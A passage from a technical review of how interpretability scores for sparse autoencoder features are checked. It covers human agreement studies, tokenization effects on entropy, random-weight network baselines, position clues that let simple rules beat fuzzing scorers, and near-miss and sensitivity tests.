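The overall percentage overstates how well the score matches human judgment, because the researchers deliberately included about as many distant pairs as close ones, and distant pairs are rare in practice. Feature scores in the SAEs they used have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19. If the scores were bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.17, about 60% of randomly chosen pairs would differ by less than 0.2. Going by the table above, people would then agree with the score on roughly 68% of all pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

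The two kinds of SAE in the study have average scores of 0.19 and 0.23, and the original neurons average 0.01. When two scores differ by about 0.2, as they do between features and neurons, people agree with the score about two times in three. That supports the claim that SAE features are more monosemantic than neurons, though less strongly than the 79% figure suggests. For pairs as close as the two SAE averages, people agree with the score barely more often than chance.

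Pach and colleagues don't report how often participants agreed with each other, so we don't know how closely any score could match their judgments. If people often disagree about close pairs, no score could do much better than 56% on those pairs. The choice of embedding model hardly mattered, as scores from DINOv2 and from CLIP each matched the majority on about 81% of the pairs.

The question also suits the score rather well, because participants judge which images look more similar and the score is an average similarity. Participants would probably choose the images for a feature that detects one breed of dog over those for a feature that detects all plants, and the dog feature would probably also score higher, even if both features were perfectly clean.

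### Clarity and the number of themes

Dreyer and colleagues ran a separate study for each of three SemanticLens measures, with more than 218 participants in total.

- **Similarity.** Participants saw three groups of ten images. Two groups came from the same neuron and one from another, and the task was to find the outlier and say how similar it was to the others.
- **Clarity.** Participants chose the clearer of two groups of images and rated how easy a group's common theme was to understand, on a five-point scale.
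- **Polysemanticity.** Participants saw 20 images from one neuron and said whether they had one theme, two themes, three or more, or none.

The researchers report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's answers. In the third study, the polysemanticity measure generally predicted the answers better than clarity did. This is useful evidence because the third study is one of the few that ask people about polysemanticity directly, so a person looking at the Tuesday-and-pickle feature can answer that it responds to two concepts.

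The scoring of the answers is a little odd. "One" counts as 0, "two" and "three or more" both count as 1, and "none" counts as 0.5, so a neuron whose images have nothing in common is placed halfway between monosemantic and polysemantic. The measure itself also happens to give middling values to unrelated images.

The researchers also discarded many results. They kept 74 of 90 in the clarity study and 85 of 108 in the polysemanticity study, but only 59 of 108 in the similarity study. Dropping participants who do badly on questions with known answers is normal and sensible. But in the similarity study, they also dropped people whose confidence did not fall as similarity rose. This removed participants for not behaving as expected, which may have raised the correlation.

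Even after this filtering, participants found the outlier only 85.6% of the time. A program that picked the two groups with the most similar embeddings and called the third the outlier was right more than 97% of the time. Since the correct answer is known, we can say the program did better at the task than the people meant to validate it. Dreyer and colleagues point out that crowd workers have an incentive to hurry.

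### Ratings of written explanations

In the first large project on automatic explanations, Bills and colleagues showed people the same texts and activations that their simulator had been given, along with five proposed explanations of the neuron, and asked them to rate and rank the explanations. People tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently as the gap between the scores grew. The study of image grids found the same pattern. But people were comparing explanations of the same neuron, so the result doesn't show that scores are comparable between neurons. Explanations written by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms, so the low scores weren't due only to GPT-4.

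More recent checks are smaller. Liu and colleagues had two researchers experienced with SAEs rate 40 of DAFI's functional interpretations, which connect what activates a feature with what it makes the model write. Neither saw the automatic scores or the other's ratings. Scores from a language-model judge had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two sets of ratings, and agreed with them in 95% and 92.5% of cases on whether an interpretation was good enough. This supports the judge's 1-to-5 rating of the connection between a feature's activation and its effect on output. The comparison didn't include DAFI's input score, which tests a description on newly written texts.

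A scoring method can agree well with people on one question and poorly on another. Fuzzing agreed well with people in the intruder comparison, but it agreed less than SFAL did with the expert ratings of descriptions that Mercorio and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B. A person can find a feature's examples coherent and still think its description is bad.

When the question calls for expertise, a high rate of agreement can also hide a serious difference. Suppose a language model and a group of psychologists both judge whether 1,000 candidate features are valid indicators of psychological traits. The model keeps 400 and the psychologists keep 200, with 150 in common. Both reject 550, so they agree on 700 of the 1,000, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but two judges who kept features at random at those rates would already agree on 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

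κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In this invented case, the model accepts three quarters of the features that the psychologists accept, but the psychologists reject more than 60% of the ones it accepts. The model could still be good at spotting coherent features, because a feature that fires on parties may be coherent but a poor indicator of extraversion. Coherence scores therefore can't establish whether a feature should be named after a psychological concept.

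*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) looks for features that control personality traits in a model's writing. A language model judges whether boosting or suppressing a feature changes the writing as expected, and people provide a second check. If people review only the features a model has accepted, they can remove its false positives but can't recover features it wrongly rejected. With the 1,000 invented candidates, such a review would miss 50 features, a quarter of those the psychologists wanted to keep. The review would still look successful, because people would have approved every feature on the final list.

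### No human check of entropy

Nobody appears to have compared token entropy with human judgments of the same features. Takahashi and colleagues labelled some neurons by hand, but only after choosing them for low semantic entropy. Liu and Deng checked their classifier, which includes output entropy, against a language model.

Entropy ranks the three invented features in nearly the reverse of the order most people would choose. But real SAEs contain many features that fire on a single word, and these are very easy to recognize in an intruder test. Low entropy might therefore correlate moderately well with human accuracy overall but fail on broad concepts. A single correlation would hide that failure, so it would be better to report results separately for features with high and low entropy.

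For images, checking a score against human judgment requires little new work. Pach and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes the participants' choices for all 1,000 pairs and every feature's activations on 50,000 ImageNet images. Those images have class labels, so anyone with the files could compute each feature's label entropy and count how often participants preferred the set with the lower value.

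### The precedent of topic models

Research on topic models went through a similar cycle more than a decade earlier. Researchers used to compare these models mainly by how well they predicted unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder test and found that models that predicted better often had topics that made less sense to people.

The field then moved to automatic measures of coherence. One of the most popular is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two of a topic's top words occur together than they would by chance:

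NPMI(a, b) = ln(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))) / (−ln p(a, b))

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that only occur together. If "apple" and "pear" each appear in 1% of documents and both appear in 0.5%, their NPMI is ln 50 / ln 200, or 0.74. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words, which makes it similar to the average cosine.

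Researchers had validated these measures against human judgments of older topic models. Neural topic models later kept getting higher coherence scores, and papers reported this as progress. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues (2021) had people judge one classical model and two neural ones through word intrusion tests and direct ratings of topics. The automatic measure ranked one model best in cases where the human judgments showed no clear best model.

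The measure had stayed the same while the models changed. A score's correlation with human judgment is specific to the population of things it was measured on. It may no longer hold when a new method produces different kinds of features, or when researchers pick designs because they score well. This matters for SAEs because people use these scores to compare new designs with old ones, and the human data for text features comes from SAEs of a single design, for a single small model. Claiming that a new kind of SAE is more interpretable because it has a higher fuzzing or embedding score assumes that the correlation also holds for the new design, as topic-model researchers assumed about coherence.

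*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found a similar mismatch for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. People and an image classifier tried to label images in which only the parts highlighted by a method were visible. People's accuracy differed clearly from method to method, but the classifier's accuracy gave no clear ranking, so testing only the classifier would not have shown which methods helped people.

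The obvious remedy is to repeat a small human study whenever the thing being scored changes. A study of 50 features would usually detect a serious failure, such as a drop in the true correlation from 0.78 to 0.3 on a new SAE. At 15 rounds per feature, that is 750 judgments, perhaps a day's work for one person.

### Whether people are the right standard

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and consider language-model judges valid only as far as they agree with it. There is a good argument for this, since "interpretable" means interpretable to someone. If the purpose is for people to understand a network, a score they consistently disagree with has failed by definition.

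Interpretability covers several properties, and people judge some of them better than others. They are the natural authority on whether a set of examples makes sense and whether a description is clear. Activations can settle whether a description predicts where a feature fires, without human judges. Agreement with people is not relevant evidence of whether the model learned the feature in training. For example, human judges would presumably have given high marks to the single-word features of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model.

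The choice of human judges also matters. Studies have used both crowd workers and interpretability researchers, who would not always agree with each other or with a specialist in the feature's subject. Someone without medical training may see unrelated brown spots where a dermatologist sees one type of lesion. The best judge of a feature is a careful person who knows the subject, but such people are expensive, so the field has come to rely on hurried crowd workers and its own researchers.

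A score that outperforms people should not necessarily be marked down for disagreeing with them. When embeddings find the outlier 97% of the time and participants find it 86% of the time, the disagreements are mostly human errors, and training the score to match people more closely would make it worse. If the task has no correct answer, such as rating coherence from 1 to 5, researchers can't tell a human error from a fault in the score. Tasks with known answers are therefore better tests. A researcher could mix the examples of two clean features, as Dreyer and colleagues did to screen their participants, and measure how often people and scores wrongly rate the mixture as interpretable. This would show directly how often each would accept a feature that combines unrelated concepts, such as Tuesday and pickles.

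## Checking how far a score depends on tokenization

People judge features by words, but most text scores count or mark tokens. Token boundaries are set before the model is trained, mainly by how often strings of characters occur. If a score changes a lot when only the tokenization changes, it is partly measuring the tokenizer.

### How one word gets several IDs

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The tokenizer starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this many times. To tokenize new text, it applies the same merges in the same order, so common words end up as single tokens and rare words remain split into several.

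The invented weekday feature has eight IDs for two words because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it and treat capital and small letters as different characters. A word in a language with two scripts can have even more IDs. Serbian speakers write Tuesday as "utorak" or "уторак", and the two forms have no tokens in common.

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024), Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues counted tokens that differ from another token only in spacing, capitalization or a plural ending. These near duplicates made up 35% (Llama 2) to 46% (Claude 2.1) of the vocabularies they checked. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) proposes separate tokens for word boundaries and capitals, so that all spellings of a word can share one entry. With such a tokenizer, the weekday feature could fire on two IDs instead of eight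 and still respond to the same words.

### Entropy before and after merging spellings

Token entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(token) = H(word) + H(spelling | word)

The first part is the spread over words after merging their spellings. The second is the average spread over the spellings of each word.

| Invented feature | H(token) | H(word) | H(spelling given word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
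| "Tuesday-and-pickle" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "Weekday" | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Merging can't do better than a tie, because nothing in the spelling shows that Monday belongs with Tuesday and pickle does not.

Schäfer and colleagues showed how arbitrary the spelling part can be by giving each of 16,000 tokens a second ID and choosing between the two at random throughout the training text. Any feature that treated the two IDs alike would gain exactly 1 bit of entropy. The model learned to treat them similarly, with an average cosine of about 0.8 between their embeddings.

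Real variants are less alike, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4 between their embeddings. Merging them before training hurt the model about as much as removing 5% to 10% of its training data. One reason is that " he" is a pronoun, while "he" without a space can be part of "breathe". The models in these experiments were small, but this example applies to any model. A feature that fires on both the pronoun and the "he" in "breathe" has a merged entropy of zero, which makes it look cleaner than it is, so both the raw and merged figures are worth reporting.

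Other measures of concentration have the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half of their activation on those tokens, so many supposed reasoning features may mostly be responding to particular words. But a feature that fires equally on 20 colour words, each with four spellings, would have only 37.5% of its activation on its top 30 tokens, and so would not appear to depend on particular tokens. Merging the spellings of each word would raise that share to 100%.

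### Correcting for vocabulary size

The highest possible token entropy, log₂ V for a vocabulary of V tokens, is 15.0 bits for the 32,000 tokens in Takahashi and colleagues' models and 18.0 bits for a vocabulary of 256,000. The obvious correction is to divide by the maximum:

normalized entropy = H / log₂ V

This normalization is reasonable for broad features, whose activation spreads over more IDs in a larger vocabulary. For narrow features, it can make scores differ between vocabularies even when the entropy is the same. If both vocabularies contain the weekday feature's eight spellings, its entropy is 3 bits in each, but its normalized entropy is 0.20 in the smaller vocabulary and 0.17 in the larger. Normalizing also doesn't remove the effect of duplicate IDs. When every token gets a second ID, as in Schäfer and colleagues' experiment, a single-token feature's normalized entropy rises from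 0 to 0.07.

Another option is to compare the feature's activation with the text itself. If p(d) is token d's share of the activation and q(d) is its share of the text, the relative entropy is:

D = Σ p(d) · log₂(p(d) / q(d))

Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on every occurrence of its tokens, and those tokens together make up a share Q of the text. Then D is log₂(1/Q), however many IDs the tokens have. If weekday tokens make up one in 4,096 tokens, D is 12 bits before and after merging. But the Tuesday-and-pickle feature would also get 12 bits if its tokens made up the same share of the text, because D here depends only on how rarely the feature fires.

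Adding up activation by word is a simpler way to compare two models. If both models are run on the same text, the words are the same, so there is no need to correct for vocabulary size.

### Marked tokens and word pieces

If a tokenizer splits " pickle" into " pick" and "le", the word isn't certain until the second piece, so a pickle feature would probably fire on "le". Such a feature would require the model to rebuild the whole word internally from its pieces, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites evidence that models can do this.

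Several scores would be misleading for this feature. Its token entropy is zero, the same as for a feature that fires on every "le", including those in "simple" and "table". An embedding of the isolated token is unrelated to pickles. An explainer given examples that all have "le" marked might produce "words ending in 'le'".

Word pieces can also make a test too easy. Fuzzing and intruder detection both use passages with marks on the wrong tokens. If a feature fires on whole words but many of the wrong marks land mid-word, a judge can spot those marks without understanding the feature. This should happen more often in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into small pieces.

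The explainer and scorer also have their own tokenizers, so putting brackets around part of a word can make them split it in unusual places. *Broken Tokens?* found that language models are robust to unusual splits, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this depends on the language. A feature could therefore get a lower score in one language because the scorer handles split words less well in that language.

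Detection uses unmarked text, where a fragment is hard to notice. This may partly explain why Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features, which respond to fragments more often than stable ones do, got lower detection scores. The stable group had 4.5 times as many perfect scores. However, the unstable features may simply be worse.

Tokenization also affects how much text fits in a passage with a fixed number of tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the 32-token examples that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer hold about 25 words. In a language that needs three tokens per word, they hold about 11, so the explainer has much less context.

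### Features tied to a single token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, where many short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence, so an SAE can reduce its error a lot by memorizing them.

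For the same set of SAEs, Cho and colleagues report that only 1.48% of features are single-token features. This figure is too high because they divided the 364 single-token features found in all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. The share is 0.12% across all layers and 1.35% in the first layer alone.

The two estimates differ so much mainly because they use different definitions. Dooms and Wilhelm count features that help to reconstruct a token, while Cho and colleagues require one token to dominate. Cho and colleagues' count also depends heavily on how they treat spelling. Their lexical purity ignores leading spaces and capitals, but their gap ratio does not. A feature that fired equally on " bank" and " Bank" would have a purity of 1 and a gap ratio of 0, and would fail the test. They also require a leading space, to exclude word fragments. Without this rule, the count would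 be 4,227 instead of 364. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, the rule would exclude nearly everything.

Cho and colleagues also removed single-token features one at a time and measured the model's score for the corresponding token. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the score fell significantly more than when they removed control features. In Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. This is good evidence that features tied to one token can have a real effect on the model's output. However, these were not the 364 features above. Cho and colleagues found this set by comparing feature directions with token embeddings, because the first method found hardly any single-token features in one family of SAEs.

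Dooms and Wilhelm would rather keep such features out of the SAE altogether. Their tokenized SAE adds a table with one learned vector L(t) for each token ID t:

x ≈ b + L(t) + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The table supplies the model's usual activity for that token, so the features can represent the context instead. The SAE needed about 25% fewer active features to reach the same reconstruction quality.

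In a blind comparison, they scored 20 features by hand for consistency and for complexity, where 1 means a single token and 5 means deep meaning:

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard, with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Dooms and Wilhelm urge caution because the sample is small. They also report that a mistake kept the standard SAE's table from training in their reconstruction tests. If they used the same SAE here, its table held only its starting values, which were the model's activity for each token without context, though these may have been enough for this test.

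The increase in complexity is large, and a score based only on consistency would not detect it in the standard SAE. Token entropy would probably rise with the table, so treating low entropy as good would favor the SAE with the simpler features. The table also depends on the tokenizer. " Tuesday" and "Tuesday" get separate entries, and for a word split into several tokens, the entry covers only the current token.

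### One token, several meanings

To find out whether an SAE represents more than token identity, one can keep the token the same and change its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,112 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a word that GPT-2 stores as one token. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" can refer to where astronauts walk or to a gap between someone's teeth.

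For each pair, the researchers check whether the same SAE feature is most active on the word in both sentences. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning. Their main summary metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Standard SAEs had higher F1 scores than two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, which others developed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

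F1 is a poor choice for this question. If an SAE has one feature per word regardless of meaning, like the invented "bank" feature, the top feature for a word is always the same, so recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. An SAE that separates meanings but sometimes splits a single meaning can easily score lower. Accuracy would be fairer, since it gives 0.5 both to an SAE that never separates a word's uses and to one that always does.

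The specificity results are easier to interpret, although an SAE with random activations would score highest. Specificity rose from around the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers, which suggests that features in later layers depend less on token identity alone. Minegishi and colleagues point out, though, that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

To apply the same idea to a single feature, we can collect sentences with " bank" in each sense and compute the AUROC of the feature's activation between the two groups. The invented feature would get 0.5 and a feature for the financial sense would get close to 1, even though both have zero token entropy.

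### One meaning, different tokens

The reverse test keeps the meaning and changes the tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features active on the last token of the same Serbian sentences written in Latin and Cyrillic script. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. With 100 active features per sentence, these averages correspond to about 73 and 44 shared features.

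The effect depends strongly on the size of the model:

| Comparison | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Unrelated sentence, different script | 0.41–0.42 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script matters less than paraphrasing. This is true on average and clearly so for the largest model, but for the smallest model, changing the script matters more.

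The study used only 30 sets of sentences and looked at the last token, which is an unusual choice. If the sentences end with a full stop, the last token is the same in both scripts. The unrelated sentences would share it too, so the comparison between 0.58 and 0.28 still holds. But the comparison would mainly cover features that summarize a sentence, and features that fire on a particular word, such as the word for Tuesday, might behave differently.

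In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of test passages rather than the script. They trained some SAEs on the model's average activity over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. A feature of such an SAE has one activation per chunk rather than per token, so individual tokens can't be marked and token entropy doesn't apply. They then looked for features that detect kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, and rewrote the passages to remove telltale words like "wait". The best chunk-based SAE's backtracking feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the features of two token-based SAEs detected less than 5%. On the original passages, across all five kinds of reasoning, one of the token-based SAEs did best, so a test on unmodified text would have favored the wrong SAE.

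Wang and colleagues tested only one feature per SAE for each kind of reasoning. A broader comparison used 1,000 random features from each SAE. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. Of the best chunk-based SAE's features, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% of an ordinary SAE's.

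Cho and colleagues compared single-token features from GPT-2 and Gemma, which use different tokenizers. They found that 24% of the GPT-2 features had a Gemma counterpart with a similar description, but that no tokens matched in written form. The lack of matches is surprising because both vocabularies are full of English words. The two tokenizers mark a leading space with different characters, so comparing the raw strings would find no matches even for identical words.

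None of these studies scores the same features under two tokenizations, and nobody else appears to have done so. The size of tokenization's effect on embedding, explanation and intruder scores is therefore unknown.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy, because a model can read the same text split into tokens in many different ways without changing its vocabulary. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* describes this as a controlled way to alter a model's internal processing while keeping the prompt the same. One could score a few hundred features on the usual split and again on another. Unusual splits could lower scores simply because they differ from what the model and the SAE saw in training. Splitting only a few words differently in each passage would reduce this problem.

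### Checks to run

The first two checks need no language model and can use activations that are already stored.

1. Compute entropy over token IDs, then again after removing leading spaces and capitals. Report both values. Check pairs such as " may" and " May" before treating them as one word.
2. Compute entropy by word. Give each occurrence of a word the highest activation among its pieces, because adding the pieces up would give extra weight to words with many of them. Languages without spaces need a separate program to find the words.
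3. For scores that use marked tokens, extend every mark to the whole word, in the activating and non-activating passages alike. Measure passage length in words, and score about 200 features again.
4. Compare the old and new rankings. Some change is normal, so use the change between two random halves of the texts as a baseline. If marking whole words changes the ranking more than that, the score depends on tokenization.
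5. If a feature fires on only one word, test it on sentences that use the word in different senses.
6. For a feature that matters to a conclusion, split its main word differently and run the model again. If the weekday feature still fires when the model reads " Tuesday" as " Tues" and "day", it responds to the word and not just to one token ID.

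## Checking that a score does not reward shallow coherence

A feature that fires only on the word "file" is easy to describe and recognize, so it scores well on most measures, even if it comes from a network that has learned nothing. Its examples have shallow coherence, meaning that they look alike for a trivial reason, in this case a shared token. Examples can also look alike because they are near-copies, and a score can be high because the program that prepared the examples left a clue in their format.

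### A network with random weights

Bricken and colleagues compared their trained model with a randomized one, and the automatic explanation scores told the two apart. But their model had only one layer. Heap and colleagues ran the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Input vector for each token |
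|---|---|---|
| Trained | as trained | as trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, but always the same for a given token |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | random, as above | as trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training began | random, but always the same for a given token |
| Control | as trained | new random noise at every occurrence |

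Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and then scored the descriptions. A fuzzing curve plots correct acceptances against false ones at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. For the largest model, the fuzzing curves of the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results.

The control keeps nearly all the trained weights but scores near chance, while the randomized versions have none of those weights and score about as well as the trained model. The scores therefore depend on a given token always entering the network in the same form, and whether the network has learned anything seems to matter much less.

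Token entropy did distinguish the trained model from the randomized networks, but it was generally lower in the randomized networks, so treating low entropy as good would favor their features. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores.

The printed examples show how shallow the coherence can be. In all three top examples of one feature from a randomized network, the active token is "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The explainer described this feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. It described a feature from the trained network as economic concepts and development, and that feature's top examples all have "Development" as an active token. From these examples alone, it would be hard to tell which feature came from the trained network.

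One reply is that the random networks preserve the sparse structure of text, in which any particular word or topic is rare. Suppose a model's input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, though different ones. An SAE could recover them correctly. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a small untrained network can make its inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

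This is a good defence of the SAEs, since the "Stark" feature may detect a token perfectly. But this defence doesn't help anyone who wants to use a high score as evidence that the model learned the feature.

The result has limits. In the smallest models, randomized networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones, which is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues found. The overlap at larger sizes is also based on only 100 features per SAE. If individual AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.02, so the comparison could easily miss a gap of a few hundredths. Because it compares averages, it also does not rule out a minority of features that only training can produce.

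The scores can also miss a bad SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, a very narrow SAE with only four active features per token reconstructed the model's activity much worse than the standard one did, but its explanation scores were similar.

### A rule that never reads the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen tested how well a scorer could do while ignoring the description it is supposed to use. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. Each activating example is a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. The pipeline marks the active tokens in these examples and arbitrary tokens in the non-activating ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with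 0.838 for the language-model scorers, which read the description and the text.

Moving the peak away from the centre doesn't solve the problem, because other clues remain:

| Examples | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia | the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia | the number of marks is unlike the non-activating examples' | 0.969 | 0.838 |
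| Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia | the number of marks is unlike the non-activating examples' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 Small, built with EleutherAI's current code | the 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | not run |

The last row is easy to check. The code marks the 25th token in every non-activating example, and only 4.3% of activating ones have a mark there. The rule is therefore right about 95.7% of activating examples and all the others, which averages to 0.978. In general, a rule that sees only the marks can score at most

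½ · (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two classes in the probability of any set of mark patterns. If both classes have the same distribution of marks, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5.

The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. Only their positions in the non-activating examples are in doubt. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on 523 of the 1,001 runs, barely more than half. The rule based on the number of marks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on their positions. Non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

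Some evidence suggests that the scorers did not rely on the clue from the centre token. For each of three scorers, that clue contradicted the right answer in 16 examples, yet the scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples and rejected all 5 of the others. Heap and colleagues also used EleutherAI's pipeline, and scores on their control were near chance. If their version also marked a fixed position, a scorer that had learned to exploit it would have done well on that control. The scorers may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. But features that fire sharply might be easier both for the scorers and for a method that counts marks.

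Giving a scorer another feature's description directly tests whether it uses the description. Chen ran this test on simulation scoring, using ordinary web text cut at random offsets so that the peak activation could be anywhere in the excerpt. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. The correlation between its predictions and the true activations averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on position alone reached 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. On clean examples, then, a simulation score shows that the description carries information.

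On Neuronpedia's original windows, Jev's average was 0.478, well below the 0.72 or so from always predicting activity on the centre token. But it ranked 49 features similarly on both kinds of text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, when noise in the two sets would have limited it to about 0.9. Chen's pre-specified test did not show that the clue reorders features. These results give reason to distrust the levels of the scores, but they do not establish that the rankings are safe, because they cover only one scorer, one SAE and simulation.

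A different weakness of OpenAI's original simulation data is that a predictor can outscore GPT-4 by knowing only which texts activate a neuron, not which tokens in them are responsible. Each neuron's file lists its five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given this order, so it couldn't have used the same shortcut.

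Copying the pattern of marks from activating examples onto non-activating ones would remove the clues from fuzzing. Chen derives this fix but hasn't tested it. Detection has no marks to exploit. In intruder detection, a rule could look for the passage whose marks are unusually scattered, but nobody appears to have measured how well that works.

### Near misses and newly written texts

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested descriptions on random non-activating texts and on near misses, where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. One language model described 100 random features in each of eight models, and a second predicted from the description whether the feature fires on a text. These are the AUROCs for four of the models:

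| Model | Random texts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Over all eight models, the average falls from 0.79 to 0.68, so about 40% of the apparent skill above chance disappears. Many descriptions identify the general area but not what distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. The order of the models also changes. Gemma 2 9B leads GPT-2 by 0.08 on random texts but is level with it on near misses. Gemma's features may still be better, because its SAE has almost five times as many of them, so each feature's nearest neighbour is probably closer and harder to tell apart.

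Near misses test whether a description is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature fires on everything it should:

1. Collect 15 activating examples, each with ten tokens of context on either side of the active one.
2. Have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description.
3. Run the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

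They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Some of this is noise, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would fire on half their texts or fewer by chance. Practically none would fire on a fifth or fewer, so the 23 are real failures.

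Some texts may have failed because GPT-4.1 mini wrote bad imitations. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's activating examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating examples. This is fairly strong evidence that the imitations were good, although it covers only 62 failed texts. A feature might still respond to a detail that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, in which case it is narrower than it looks but not unreliable.

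Another known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra, and activating one feature is sparser than activating two. This may help explain why average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider.

The method leaves out many features. Tian and colleagues required each feature to have 15 activating examples in two million tokens and to fire on at least 90% of its examples after they were shortened. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed, so the figures provide little evidence about rare features or those that need a long context.

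Sensitivity doesn't detect mixed concepts either. A model shown examples of the invented Tuesday-and-pickle feature would write some texts about Tuesdays and others about pickles. All of them would activate the feature, so the feature would get a perfect score.

### Statistics that ignore a bad description

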